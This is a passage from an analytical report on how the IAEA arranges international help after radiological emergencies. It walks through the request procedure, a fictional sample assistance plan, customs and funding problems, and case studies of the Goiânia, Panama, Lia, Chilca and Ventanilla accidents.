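However, these reviews happen only when the state offering the capability requests one, and that state must also endorse the reviewers. A government that suspects its team is weak has little reason to volunteer. The IAEA can learn something by observing exercises and missions, but a state asking for help cannot assume that any outsider has tested the team it will receive. Compulsory reviews would give it more confidence but might drive away members, which ERNET's experience suggests is a serious concern.

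Registration does not oblige a state to send anyone, so the register is best understood as a list of whom to call rather than a reserve that the IAEA can deploy.

### From a request to a team on the ground

A mission passes through several offices before anyone boards an aeroplane. At most of these steps a government has to decide something.

| Step | Government decision | How time can be lost |
|---|---|---|
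| Request for help | The requesting state decides whether to ask, and for what | Ministries disagree, or send the request to the wrong office |
| Check in Vienna | None: the emergency response manager checks the type of event and appoints an assistance officer | The request lacks basic facts |
| Assessment mission, if needed | The requesting state decides whether to receive it | Experts have to travel before the state knows what to ask for |
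| Search and alert | None: the assistance officer searches the register and alerts national warning points | The alert does not reach the right official |
| Offers | Each state approached decides whether it can help, and on what terms | The team is busy, or ministries have to agree on money |
| Choice of offers | The requesting state decides what to accept | It compares terms or waits for a better offer |
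| Assistance action plan | All the governments involved agree on the text and sign it | One clause causes a dispute, or an official is away |
| Departure | The assisting state releases its team and the requesting state lets it in | Visas, flights and customs papers are not ready |

The first delay can come before the IAEA receives a request. By 2001, the IAEA reported, it had seen considerable delays when requests were not sent to its emergency centre through a competent authority or a mission in Vienna. A hospital director who writes to a colleague abroad may get excellent advice, but the letter does not start the international procedure.

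If a request reaches Vienna and nobody has registered the necessary capability, the assistance officer may contact states that have shown it in an exercise or an earlier emergency. The officer may also propose a fact-finding team, or assessment mission, which gives immediate advice and recommends what else to send. The mission adds a journey, but it may save time overall if the government would otherwise ask for the wrong kind of help.

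The alert then goes to the national warning point, the government's round-the-clock contact, which passes it to the competent authority and the official who coordinates the registered capabilities. They have to find out whether the people and equipment are free. The competent authority also coordinates with the foreign ministry or the mission in Vienna. To save time, the IAEA asks states to decide beforehand who may sign an assistance action plan. It also asks them to put their teams on standby, if available, before the details are settled.

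Agreeing on the plan is probably the slowest step when several states are involved. The assistance officer drafts it with the requesting state, the assisting states and any participating international organisations, and all of them and the IAEA must sign it. Under the manual, the IAEA asks for the teams to be activated only after the requesting state has accepted the plan. Any later change must be coordinated with everyone again. If one of four assisting states objects to a clause, the other three may have to wait, unless the parties agree to go ahead without it.

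A plan is necessary even when all the help comes from a foreign laboratory, but the IAEA does not require one for information or simple advice. A burns specialist abroad can therefore talk to the local doctors on the first day, while the governments are still negotiating over the team. This early advice may help a patient more than anything that arrives a week later.

The Incident and Emergency Centre nominates a mission leader, and the assisting parties have to agree. Each field team also has its own leader, who works out what the team needs and keeps adjusting its plans during the mission. If several teams go, their leaders and an IAEA representative form a joint command under the mission leader. JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency services, reports in *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* that teams from Bulgaria, Canada,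 France, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States worked together under RANET in one large exercise.

The manual's rules for requests and activation set no deadline for making an offer, signing the plan or deploying a team. The only fixed periods in the sequence are for the two reports after the mission, one week for one and 60 days for the other.

The competent authorities have had trouble agreeing on times even for simpler tasks. In 2003 they asked for recommendations on how quickly a state should report an emergency. A coordinating group presented recommendations two years later, but the authorities did not accept its approach and asked for a more realistic proposal "in line with actual capabilities", according to the IAEA.

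The manual sets no target for how quickly a plan should be signed, so a requesting state has no official figure to plan with. With a target of, say, 48 hours, the IAEA could record which missions missed it and at which step. This would be more useful than a binding deadline for deployment, which would not achieve much because a state that could not meet it could decline the request.

### The sample plan for State E

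The manual includes a complete assistance action plan for an invented case. Radioactive contamination has spread in Township, in "State E", and members of the public have received too high a dose. The plan's dates give some idea of what the IAEA regards as a reasonable schedule, but they are fictional, so they are not evidence of how fast real missions are.

State E's atomic authority asks for help on 29 March 2017. The IAEA and four assisting states sign the plan the same day, State E signs on 30 March, and the plan takes effect on 31 March. The teams, including foreign doctors, reach Township on 3 April. They start work the next day, six days after the request, and leave on 11 April.

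The same-day signatures look very optimistic. Four governments would have to receive the alert, find their experts, settle their terms and approve a common text within hours. According to the cover page, the IAEA prepared the plan on 30 March, a day after most of the parties had signed it.

States A, B and C send field teams totaling 15 people. State A's five include a specialist in radiation injuries, State B's four include an expert in recovering and transporting sources, and State C's six include specialists in public health and food safety as well as a press officer. An official from State A's nuclear regulator leads the mission. State D sends nobody, but its national laboratory and a second institute estimate doses and give medical advice remotely.

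In the first two days the teams find and mark the contaminated areas, measure dose rates and assess the threat to the public. They take blood on 6 April. By 8 April they plan how to recover the source and, if necessary, how to move patients to a specialised hospital. The chromosome counts are due on 12 April, two weeks after the request. By then the field teams have left and State D's support, which runs from 4 to 9 April, has ended. In a real emergency someone would have to extend that support, because the doctors may still need the dose estimates to decide on treatment.

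#### Money

The IAEA pays to mobilise and deploy the mission, and States A, B and C help free of charge. State D wants to recover the cost of any specialised hospital treatment "wholly or partly". The plan doesn't specify a price, a ceiling or what share State D would recover, even though months in a specialised hospital could easily cost more than the rest of the mission. State D's annex lists no special conditions, which could lead to a dispute over the bill.

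Even when the help is free, State E has to arrange and pay for hotels, local transport, an English-speaking counterpart or translator, a workroom, power supplies and communications. These are small sums for most governments, but finding an interpreter who can explain a radiation burn to a frightened family may take some effort.

#### Immunity and claims

State E promises the necessary privileges and immunities to "the IAEA, its officials and experts", under the agency's 1959 agreement on them. The clause does not mention the staff of States A, B and C. A doctor from State A could argue that she is working as an IAEA expert. Otherwise, she would have to rely on State E's general promise in the plan to observe the Assistance Convention. For claims, the plan refers to Article 10 of the Convention.

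This works if State E has accepted the treaty's rules in full. If it has opted out of them, as Peru has, copying the sample would leave the doctor with the same gaps as before. The parties would have to write new clauses on immunity and claims while trying to sign quickly. A better sample would include alternative wording for such states, which their lawyers could approve before an accident.

#### Media and confidentiality

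Members of the mission may not give interviews before, during or after it without first consulting the IAEA's press office and getting the agreement of State E's authorities. There is a good case for this rule, because fifteen foreigners publicly disagreeing about whether the water is safe could cause a panic. But it also gives State E a veto over what the visiting experts say in public, even if the government is playing down the danger. The mission must still give the IAEA a factual overview of the emergency, so a government cannot hide the findings from the agency.

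All the parties treat the information and reports as classified until they agree to release them. They may still use parts of the reports to describe their own role and share lessons, but they may not use sensitive medical data, personal information or material from classified annexes. For example, State A's regulator could tell a conference how its team found the contamination without naming a patient. The parties must make every effort to coordinate what they release.

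### Why equipment can be slower than people

A doctor with a passport can take the next flight if the requesting state quickly issues any visa needed, but equipment is harder to send. A detector has to clear customs in both countries, on the way out and on the way back. If officials treat it as an ordinary import, they may ask for duty or a deposit, or hold it until someone produces the right form.

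The ATA Carnet is meant to prevent this. It is a customs document that lets equipment enter a country temporarily without duty or import tax, and the same carnet covers all four crossings. The World Customs Organization administers the system. The IAEA encourages field teams to obtain a carnet for everything they might take, which they should do long before an emergency.

The requesting state may not accept the carnet. The carnet also works only for goods that leave the country again, which excludes disposable gloves, protective suits, drugs and any pumps that the assisting state donates. A detector with caesium in its casing may have to stay for decontamination and could miss the 12-month limit. In any of these cases, the team needs help from the requesting state's customs service, whose officials may not know of the Assistance Convention.

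Besides customs clearance, some equipment needs separate shipping papers because it counts as hazardous material. Lead containers are heavy, and the mobile radiation laboratories that States A and C bring to Township will not fit in the luggage hold of a passenger jet. The IAEA therefore expects states to plan in advance how they would ship their equipment, including approvals, packaging and transport.

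A team can reduce the delay by travelling in two groups. The doctors and a few people with hand-held instruments go first, and the heavy equipment follows. The advance group can examine patients, check the most dangerous places and borrow local instruments. It can also find out what equipment the country already has, which may make part of the second shipment unnecessary.

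## Goiânia, 1987: the first request

In September 1987, seven months after the Assistance Convention took effect, two men took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people in central Brazil. Four people died. Brazil asked the IAEA for help, and the accident became the first test of the agency's role under the treaty, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). Nine countries sent experts or equipment, although Brazil and seven of the nine had not yet ratified the treaty.

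### From the clinic to the scrapyard

A private radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building around the end of 1985. It left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137 and did not tell the regulator, Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN). On 13 September 1987 two men who had heard that the building contained something valuable removed the part that held the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. One of them punctured the source capsule with a screwdriver.

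He sold the pieces on 18 September to a scrap dealer, who noticed that the contents glowed blue in the dark and invited friends and relatives to look. The capsule held 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt that crumbles and dissolves easily. Visitors took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

Several of them fell ill, and doctors diagnosed food allergies or tropical diseases. On 28 September the dealer's wife, convinced that the powder was killing her family, took the remains of the source by bus to the city's health department. The same day a doctor at the tropical diseases hospital began to suspect radiation. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a meter from a uranium prospecting office. It went off the scale while he was some distance away, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached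 the health department in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

CNEN and the local authorities then monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. Twenty needed hospital treatment, and four of these died within four weeks of admission, including the dealer's wife and his six-year-old niece. Workers demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

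### The first five days

Brazil brought the accident under control largely by itself. CNEN's emergency coordinator left Rio de Janeiro, more than 1,300 kilometres away, on the evening of 29 September and arrived half an hour after midnight. By then the local authorities had evacuated the worst areas they knew of and opened the Olympic stadium for screening. Later on 30 September, a crew lowered a section of sewer pipe over the source, which was sitting on a chair in a courtyard, and filled the pipe with concrete. A military aircraft took six patients to a naval hospital in Rio on 1 October, and four more followed on 3 October. By then the responders had found and closed off the main contaminated sites.

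The naval hospital had a ward for radiation casualties because the emergency plan for Brazil's nuclear power plant required one. The plan also provided a control room with good communications. Both were useful, though neither was meant for an accident with a stolen medical source.

The response also had serious gaps. At first only five people were available to handle the radiation measurements. Nobody at the general hospital in Goiânia had training in treating contaminated patients, so the first 11 waited unattended, during a strike, until specialists arrived. The doctors expected to use up the country's stocks of Prussian Blue, a drug that binds caesium in the gut so the body excretes it. Brazil asked a research institute in Neuherberg, West Germany, for more.

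The Brazilian responders already had some foreign guidance in print. The deputy coordinator had read a report on a similar 1983 accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and therefore recommended a thorough survey before cleanup began. The doctors set up their ward according to an American guide to treating contaminated patients. This is a good argument for publishing accident reports, which governments often prefer to keep confidential.

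### Who sent what

Brazil informed the IAEA soon after the discovery and asked for help. The IAEA's *Radiation sources*, an article from late 1988, separately lists the help that the agency arranged and the help that governments sent directly. The table combines that list with each country's treaty status in October 1987, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Country | Arranged by the IAEA | Sent directly | Treaty position |
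|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | None listed | Experts, equipment or both | Had not signed |
| France | Monitoring equipment | Experts, equipment or both | Signed only |
| West Germany | Monitoring equipment | Experts, equipment or both | Applying it provisionally |
| Hungary | Monitoring equipment | None listed | Party |
| Israel | Monitoring equipment | None listed | Signed only |
| Netherlands | Monitoring equipment | None listed | Applying most of it provisionally |
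| Soviet Union | None listed | Experts, equipment or both | Party |
| United Kingdom | Monitoring equipment | Experts, equipment or both | Applying it provisionally |
| United States | Medical experts | Experts, equipment or both | Signed only |

The IAEA also sent experts from its own technical cooperation programme and arranged for dosimeters. The English article seems to attribute the dosimeters to the agency, but the IAEA's French version, *Les sources radioactives*, attributes them to the same six countries that supplied the monitoring equipment. The difference matters little for Goiânia, but it shows how loosely the agency's public account recorded its first operation of this kind.

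Six of the nine countries sent help directly, and four of those six also sent help through the IAEA. A count of only the IAEA's deliveries would therefore leave out Argentina and the Soviet Union. Leaving out the Soviet Union would be a large omission, since Soviet doctors had treated the Chernobyl casualties the year before. The IAEA probably made the most difference with Hungary, Israel and the Netherlands, which sent help only through the IAEA and which Brazil might not have thought to ask.

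The article does not date any of the deliveries, so it doesn't show how quickly the system worked. Time's *A Battle Against Deadly Dust* reports that Robert Gale, an American bone marrow specialist who had also treated Chernobyl victims, arrived in Rio on 17 October, 18 days after the physicist's first reading. Four patients died, all within four weeks of entering hospital, so a doctor arriving that day had about two weeks at most to help them.

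### What the visiting doctors could add

A Soviet doctor named Selidovkin compared the patients' blood with results from earlier accidents. Time reported that he concluded four of them had received about 600 rads (6 gray). Without treatment, a whole-body dose of about 4 gray kills roughly half the people who receive it. Later estimates for the four who died, based on damage to their chromosomes, ranged from 4.5 to just over 6 gray. If these were the same four patients, his estimate was a good one.

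Brazil already had a laboratory for chromosome counts, and blood samples from more than 110 people were analysed this way, so Selidovkin's work was more of a second opinion. It was still useful because he had seen many such patients and these exposures were unusually hard to interpret. People had spent different amounts of time near the source over two weeks, and the caesium in their bodies continued to irradiate them in hospital.

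The doctors in Rio also tried an experimental drug on eight patients: granulocyte macrophage colony stimulating factor (GM-CSF), a hormone-like substance that prompts bone marrow to make white blood cells. The IAEA called the following results questionable.

| Patients | Received GM-CSF | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 4–6 gray | Died of bleeding and infection |
| 4 | Yes | 2.5–4.4 gray | Survived |
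| 2 | No | 6.2 and 7.1 gray | Survived |

Ten patients are far too few to show whether the drug helped or harmed, even though the two with the highest radiation doses survived without it. The doctors did not assign the drug at random, and they may well have given it to those who seemed most likely to die. The total radiation dose is also a poor guide to how ill someone was. The scrap dealer survived about 7 gray, possibly because he was often out of the house and received his dose in stages, while his wife died after 5.7.

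The IAEA suggested that nobody yet knew the right dose or timing for the drug, and it asked for more studies before anyone used it in another accident. This was sensible, because emergency help can bring new treatments to patients with few other options but is a poor way to find out whether those treatments work.

### Asking before ratifying

Brazil signed the treaty on 26 September 1986, the first day it could, but did not ratify it until 4 December 1990. It became a party on 4 January 1991, more than three years after the accident. West Germany and the United Kingdom had promised on the day they signed to apply the treaty provisionally. The IAEA's *Convención sobre la pronta notificación de accidentes nucleares* (2001), which also covers the Assistance Convention, lists no declaration by Brazil, so Brazil had not made the same promise.

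Even so, the IAEA describes Brazil's request as one made under the terms of the Convention. The agency had a good basis for responding, because its duty under Article 2(6) also covers requests from its member states, which included Brazil. In this sense the request counts as an invocation of the Convention.

Article 2(6) requires parties to answer a request promptly, but only when it comes from another party. Brazil had only signed the treaty, so the article did not bind any of the nine governments that helped. The Soviet Union and Hungary were parties, but they had no more obligation to Brazil under it than Argentina did. All nine helped voluntarily, and states can lend each other equipment such as radiation monitors without a treaty. Brazil lost little by not being a party, since the treaty lets parties decline requests.

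It could have lost more if something had gone wrong, because the default rules on costs, immunities and liability did not apply. If the family of a patient treated with GM-CSF had sued a foreign doctor, the treaty would have protected that doctor even less than it protected the German doctor in Peru.

Repayment was also unsettled. The United States had made its declaration about repayment when it signed the convention in 1986, but neither country was a party in 1987, so an American claim against Brazil would have needed a basis outside the convention. The IAEA's list of helpers does not include prices or payment terms. Goiânia therefore provides no evidence on whether the convention's rules on costs work.

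When Brazil later ratified the convention, it accepted the immunities and liability rules without reservation. Four of its neighbours (Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia and Peru) have rejected one or both. A foreign doctor assisting in Goiânia would now have better legal protection than in most of those countries, unless the doctor's own country has opted out.

### Did Brazil need the help?

The IAEA judged that CNEN's institutes were "capable of doing what was necessary to manage the accident", including the dose estimates, the care of the patients and the clean-up. More than 700 people worked on the response, including CNEN staff, soldiers and employees of private companies. The first five days support the IAEA's judgement, since the Brazilians had the main sites under control two weeks before Gale arrived.

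The agency gives some of the credit to its earlier help. An IAEA programme with Brazil had started with a visit by experts and led to new laboratories and staff training. One of the doctors CNEN sent to Goiânia had finished three months' study of radiation accidents as an IAEA fellow only a few months before. Few foreign teams could have matched that doctor, who spoke the patients' language, needed no visa and set out within about a day and a half of the physicist's first reading.

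This verdict calls for some caution. The report rests mainly on information from experts whom the Brazilian government chose, and CNEN and the IAEA jointly ran the review meeting in Rio in July 1988. Both were therefore helping to assess their own performance, and both had reason to present the response as a success. The IAEA recommended that it should itself "continue in its aim to provide unbureaucratic assistance", although it also wrote that an evaluation of how it had provided and coordinated the help was still to come.

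The report is more convincing where it is unflattering, as with the unattended patients, and where it goes into detail. It rates 78 radiation monitors used in Goiânia by how well they performed. Of the seven proportional counters used to look for surface contamination, five failed or needed repair. They ran on cigarette lighter gas, and the gas sold in Brazil clogged them. Digital displays were hard to read in bright sun, and rain got into the telescopic probes. As the work went on, staff also had to use unfamiliar instruments, probably including some of the borrowed ones. Lending detectors without a technician and spare cables may not help very much.

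We can't tell from a single case what would have happened without foreign help. I think crediting that help with stopping the spread of the caesium would overstate the evidence, because the spread was mostly over before the arrival of any help whose date is known. The extra Prussian Blue may have been the most valuable contribution, given how well the drug worked. Brazil requested it directly from a German institute.

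Brazil was also not typical, because it had three nuclear research institutes, a power plant with an emergency plan, and a hospital ward ready for radiation casualties. A country with one small regulator and a few hospital physicists would have needed much more help from abroad, and much sooner. Goiânia does show that a state could get help from nine countries through two channels without having ratified the treaty, and before the IAEA set up its register of teams.

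### What CNEN wanted changed

CNEN drew 13 lessons from the accident, and the IAEA printed them as an appendix. Several are about Brazil's own arrangements, such as that inspections are of little use without penalties and that a delay in choosing a waste site can let contamination spread. Another is about public trust. Residents judged whether their homes were really clean by whether CNEN's workers would accept a cup of coffee there.

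CNEN wrote that the value of foreign help depends on the infrastructure of the country receiving it. It complained that training courses generally assumed strong organisations and known conditions, whereas many countries have mixed equipment, a harsh climate and a different style of administration. It wanted courses in developing countries as well as rich ones. In its own observations, the IAEA also called for regional training and field exercises under local conditions.

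CNEN also asked international organisations to consider keeping a record of available equipment, holding a set of instruments ready to ship, and setting up regional emergency centres on every continent. It asked for customs rules to change so that equipment could enter and leave more easily. This suggests that customs had caused trouble in 1987, though CNEN did not describe a particular delay.

CNEN wrote that experts should be ready to take part in all the work. It noted pointedly that some supposedly "better" reports came from specialists who had not taken part in the response, but it did not say whether these specialists were foreigners.

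### From requesting state to helper

Brazil later offered its own teams to other countries. It had applied to join the IAEA's first response network by 2003 but registered in RANET only after September 2020, as the 36th country. The IAEA lists radiation surveys, sampling and laboratory analysis among the capabilities Brazil added. A CNEN laboratory in Poços de Caldas can also measure radioactivity in food and the environment for other countries. The IAEA does not mention medical support, although Goiânia gave Brazilian doctors experience in this field that few others have.

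Rodrigo Bonifácio, who coordinates Brazil's registered capabilities, told the IAEA that Brazil could help because its staff had gained expertise at home and abroad. He acknowledged that CNEN also stood to benefit, because it wanted to show its skills to a public that does not always welcome nuclear technology. This is a useful motive for the IAEA to encourage, given what registration costs a government.

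RANET now provides the equipment record that CNEN asked for in 1988, but not a stock ready to ship. When Brazil joined, Argentina and Mexico were the only other Latin American countries on the register.

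## Requests after later accidents with lost sources and medical overexposures

After Goiânia, more states asked the IAEA for help when radiation had injured a small number of people. The IAEA has published dates for almost every step in four of these accidents, which happened at a cancer hospital in Panama in 2000 and 2001, near the village of Lia in Georgia in 2001, and in the Peruvian districts of Chilca and Ventanilla in 2012 and 2014. Each time, a team arrived within five days of the request. It usually took much longer for the government to ask for help, and for badly burned patients to reach a hospital that could treat them.

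In Panama, hospital staff changed the way they entered data into treatment-planning software and gave 28 cancer patients too much radiation, according to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). Near Lia, Georgia, three men collecting firewood found two heavy metal cylinders in a patch of melted snow and used them as heaters for the night. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014) identifies the cylinders as strontium-90 heat sources from Soviet generators that had once powered a radio link between two hydroelectric stations.

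Both Peruvian accidents happened at night during industrial radiography, in which crews photograph welds with gamma rays. A crew pushes an iridium-192 source out of its shielded container through a flexible tube, exposes the film and pulls the source back. In both accidents the source stayed in the tube and nobody noticed. In Chilca, one worker repeatedly handled the end of the tube while making 97 exposures, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Chilca* (2018). The IAEA also reports that a worker in Ventanilla hung the tube around his neck and put the end in his vest pocket, next to his hip.

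| | Panama | Lia, Georgia | Chilca, Peru | Ventanilla, Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | August 2000 to March 2001 | 2 December 2001 | 11 January 2012 | 14 February 2014 |
| Recognition | March 2001 | 22 December 2001 | 15 January 2012 | 14 February 2014 |
| First request to the IAEA | 21 May 2001 | 4 January 2002 | 20 January 2012 | 24 April 2014 |
| Team's arrival | 26 May 2001 | 5 January 2002 | 22 January 2012 | 29 April 2014 |
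| Request for treatment abroad | None listed | 31 January 2002 | 1 February 2012 | 9 June 2014 |
| Admission abroad | None listed | 21 February 2002 | 7 February 2012 | 21 July 2014 |
| **Delay:** exposure to recognition | About 7 months for the first patients | 20 days | 4 days | Same day |
| Recognition to first request | About 2 months | 13 days | 5 days | 69 days |
| First request to team's arrival | 5 days | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
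| Team's arrival to request for treatment abroad | – | 26 days | 10 days | 41 days |
| Request for treatment abroad to admission | – | 21 days | 6 days | 42 days |
| Request under the treaty, according to the IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State a party at the time | Yes | No | Yes, without the immunity and liability rules | Yes, without the immunity and liability rules |
| Who came | Experts from France, Japan, Russia, the United States, the IAEA and the Pan American Health Organization | IAEA experts | Two French doctors and an IAEA expert | Two French specialists, one Brazilian and one from the IAEA |
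| Place of specialist treatment | Team examined patients in Panama | Moscow and Paris | Paris, later Santiago | Rio de Janeiro |
| Who paid for treatment | Unclear | Unclear | United States in Paris; free in Santiago | Free to Peru and the patient |
| Outcome | 8 of 28 patients dead by the time of the mission, at least 5 probably from radiation | One of three patients died in 2004 | Patient lost parts of three fingers | Patient in good health three years later |

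### Recognising the injury

A large dose of radiation causes vomiting within hours, and a doctor who has never seen a case will probably suspect food poisoning. The worker in Chilca discovered at about 02:20 that the source was not in its container, and he began vomiting soon afterwards. A local medical service gave him fluids and sent him home with a suspected stomach problem. A private clinic then found all three crew members stable. The company knew about the stuck source and the vomiting, but it did not realise the men had been overexposed until 15 January, when a red patch appeared on the worker's finger.

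Near Lia the men also vomited through the night. One of them saw the village doctor two days later but did not mention the cylinders, and the doctor treated him for poisoning. After one to two weeks the men had burning sensations on their backs or hands. On 22 December their families told the police, who sent the men to hospital, where doctors diagnosed radiation sickness the same day. Georgian doctors may have been unusually alert to it because eleven soldiers had suffered radiation burns at a training camp in Lilo in 1997, and four more strontium sources of the same type had turned up in 1998 and 1999.

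The hospital in Panama took longest to recognise the problem, although it had radiation specialists on its staff. Radiotherapists put metal blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. The hospital's software accepted only four blocks, and a doctor wanted five, so in August 2000 the physicists began tracing several blocks as if they were one shape, with one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges. The software calculated the correct treatment time if they traced the loops in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if they traced both in the same direction. The diagram looked right in both cases.

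Nobody checked the new method by hand or with a test beam. In November doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found no error because they assumed that the computer's calculations were correct. Auditors tested the software in February 2001, but nobody had told them about the new method and they did not try it. The physicists found the error in March.

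In Ventanilla, by contrast, the crew realised what had happened within about an hour. They wore alarm dosimeters, but the plant was so noisy that they heard the alarm only as they walked away from the machinery. The company phoned the authorities before dawn. Even so, the Ventanilla patient waited longer for specialist treatment than the patients from Lia or Chilca.

### Deciding to ask

Peru's nuclear institute requested help five days after it learned of the Chilca accident. After the Ventanilla accident two years later, Peru took 69 days to request help, although the institute had handled a similar case before.

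The workers' dosimeters probably explain part of the difference. The Chilca worker's dosimeter indicated about 7 gray to the whole body, a dose that would kill most people without treatment. Doctors later estimated his whole-body dose at 1.86 gray. The Ventanilla worker's dosimeter showed about 63 millisieverts, far too little to cause radiation sickness, and the only early symptom he reported was reddened skin. But a dosimeter measures the dose only where the person wears it. When the authorities reconstructed the accident a week later, they estimated that his hip had received 12 to 24 gray, enough to destroy the skin and the tissue beneath it.

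Peru reported the accident to the IAEA on 5 March, with an estimated dose of 16 gray to the hip. The IAEA asked for more information but did not learn how serious the worker's condition was until 23 April. It then offered its good offices, and Peru requested help the next day. After the earlier accident at Chilca, the IAEA had made the same offer on the day it received Peru's report, and Peru had also requested help the next day.

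Two cases from one country can't show that the offers prompted the requests, and Peru may have been about to ask anyway. But making an offer takes little effort, and the IAEA could have made one on 5 March. The IAEA criticises the delay in reporting the worker's condition in its conclusions. It calls the notification process adequate and does not discuss whether it should have offered help sooner.

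In Panama, the hospital's director learned of the error in mid-March, and on 24 March the health ministry asked the Pan American Health Organization to check the doses. But the hospital did not inform the radiation regulator until 14 May. Panama asked the IAEA for help a week later. The official responsible for such requests also worked with the IAEA on another project and had already told an IAEA employee about the accident. That employee alerted the duty manager on a Saturday, two days before the request arrived.

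Panama had other foreign help during the two-month gap. The Pan American Health Organization confirmed the overdoses by 16 April, and three days later consultants arrived from MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, and reproduced the error. The IAEA's team added a medical examination of all 20 surviving patients. The agency also sent its findings to every government's contact point so that other hospitals could avoid the same mistake, but the gap had delayed that warning.

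Georgia had a better reason for taking 13 days to request help. Its specialists tried to reach the cylinders on 23 December, but the road was almost impassable. They succeeded on 29 December, measured the radiation and made a video, which helped the visiting experts plan the recovery. Georgia sent its request six days later.

The accidents at Lia, Chilca and Ventanilla each led to treatment abroad. The time from exposure to admission totalled 265 days across the three accidents. Recognising the injuries took 24 of those days, and sending the first teams took eight. The governments took 164 days to decide to ask, first for a team and later for a hospital place, and arranging the places took the other 69. Ventanilla accounts for 157 of the 265 days, so the shares would look different without it. The 164 days were not all due to hesitation, since doctors sometimes have to watch a radiation burn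 for weeks to see how deep it goes.

### Treatment in a hospital abroad

Even experienced doctors can misjudge such a burn. The first IAEA team in Georgia concluded that the two worst-injured men were stable, that their burns were healing by themselves and that treatment could continue in Tbilisi. Less than a month later, a second team agreed with the local doctors that both men needed a specialised hospital. Georgia asked for places on 31 January, and three weeks later one man entered a hospital in Moscow and the other Percy, a military hospital near Paris.

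The patient in Paris had received 20 to 25 gray to part of his back. Surgeons cut away dead tissue, covered the wound with artificial skin and then grafted his own skin onto it five times. Poor blood supply kept the wound from healing, so they finally covered it with a flap of fatty tissue from his abdomen that had its own blood vessels. He went home in the spring of 2003, after more than a year in France. The man treated in Moscow, who also had tuberculosis, died in May 2004 after damage to several organs. No one can tell whether an earlier transfer would have saved him.

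By 2012 Percy had a newer method, in which specialists first map the dose using computer models and the signals that radiation leaves in bone and fingernails, so that surgeons know which tissue is likely to die. The surgeons then remove that tissue, graft skin and inject mesenchymal stem cells, bone marrow cells that appear to help wounds heal. The Chilca worker's marrow had been irradiated, so the doctors grew cells from his brother's. They gave him five rounds of injections, the largest with 206 million cells, and amputated the tip of one finger, which had received 73 gray.

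He left after about three months, and the IAEA credits the injections with shortening his stay. That may be right, but it would be unfair to compare him with the man from Lia, who had a hole in his back rather than a burned hand. By December 2012 he had new ulcers, and in May 2013 Peru made a third request. Surgeons in Santiago removed parts of three fingers and gave him more stem cells, with French doctors there to advise them. His wounds had healed by September, and the doctors recommended yearly check-ups for at least ten years.

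The man from Ventanilla reached the naval hospital in Rio 157 days after his exposure, when the tissue around his hip was already dead. The same hospital had treated the Goiânia patients. The IAEA believes that earlier surgery and stem cell treatment would have spared him much of the pain, infection and time in hospital. French experts taught the Brazilians to grow the cells and plan the surgery. His wife stayed with him in Brazil, which the IAEA thought made the treatment easier to bear, and he went home in November 2014.

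Two years later, neither Chile nor Brazil was on the IAEA's (2016) list of RANET members. The agency found these hospitals by asking around, and Percy's doctors could pass on their method because they and the hospitals' doctors had patients to treat together. If the assistance officer had searched only the register, Peru might have had to send both men to Europe.

France still appears most often in these cases. Percy treated soldiers from Lilo in 1997 as well as the patients from Lia and Chilca, and the IAEA thanked its staff for helping after an earlier radiography accident at Yanango in Peru. Germany and Russia also took some of the Lilo soldiers, so Percy is not the only option. But a serious reactor accident in France could leave Percy with little room for foreign patients.

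One of the Lilo soldiers waited by far the longest. His condition worsened again, and Georgia asked for help in May 2016. He entered Percy almost three years later, in March 2019. By then he could not walk without support and was in constant pain. After plastic surgery and stem cell injections, he could walk again. The IAEA presented the case as a success of international cooperation and gave no reason for the delay.

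### Who paid

The worker from Chilca had no insurance that covered treatment abroad, and Peru had no legal way to pay for it. On 1 February 2012 the IAEA began asking governments for a hospital place and for money. France offered the place on 2 February, and the United States offered to pay on 3 February. The same day, the IAEA finished the assistance action plan, which divided the expenses among the IAEA, France, Peru and the United States.

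The IAEA later blamed the search for money for a delay between the decision to send the patient abroad and his departure. The delay can only have been short, because the first team left Lima on 26 January after advising a transfer if he got worse, and the money was in place eight days later. But the funding depended on a foreign government agreeing within two days, and a patient with a fast-growing infection might not have been able to wait even that long.

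Cost was again a factor after the Ventanilla accident, when sending the worker abroad for treatment was discussed, although in the end neither he nor Peru had to pay. The IAEA called cost a recurrent problem in such cases, because injured workers often have no insurance or have a policy that excludes treatment abroad. It wants regulators to encourage radiography companies to buy suitable cover. This seems sensible for licensed companies, but it wouldn't help someone who finds a source in a forest.

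After Chilca, the IAEA also called for a fund that could pay for treatment quickly. In 2012, national authorities had suggested looking into a way to finance assistance missions, according to the IAEA. The 2018 manual still covers only the possible cost of starting a mission.

Where the payer is known, the helpers or a third country paid most of the treatment costs. These cases therefore do not test the treaty's rules on reimbursement, even though one of the donors was the United States, which normally expects repayment. A government that needs help for one or two patients can probably find a donor, but it would be riskier to assume the same for fifty patients.

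### Recovering the sources

Recovering a source is often less urgent than treating a patient, because guards can keep people away from the source. The cylinders near Lia lay far from any village, behind rocks that blocked much of the radiation, and their sealed steel capsules were unlikely to leak. The IAEA thought the recovery could have waited until spring if the authorities had marked the area and warned residents. Georgia recovered them in winter because local people were increasingly afraid.

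A first attempt on 6 and 7 January, with IAEA experts, failed because of the weather. For the next one, Georgian physicists and officials built a 5.5-tonne container and long-handled tools, adapted an old army truck and trained 26 soldiers. Someone standing one metre from the sources would receive 600 millisieverts an hour. The planners allowed each person at most 20 millisieverts, which meant two minutes of work at that distance. Approaching and leaving at 10 kilometres an hour added only 0.12 millisieverts, so a soldier's dose depended almost entirely on how long the work took.

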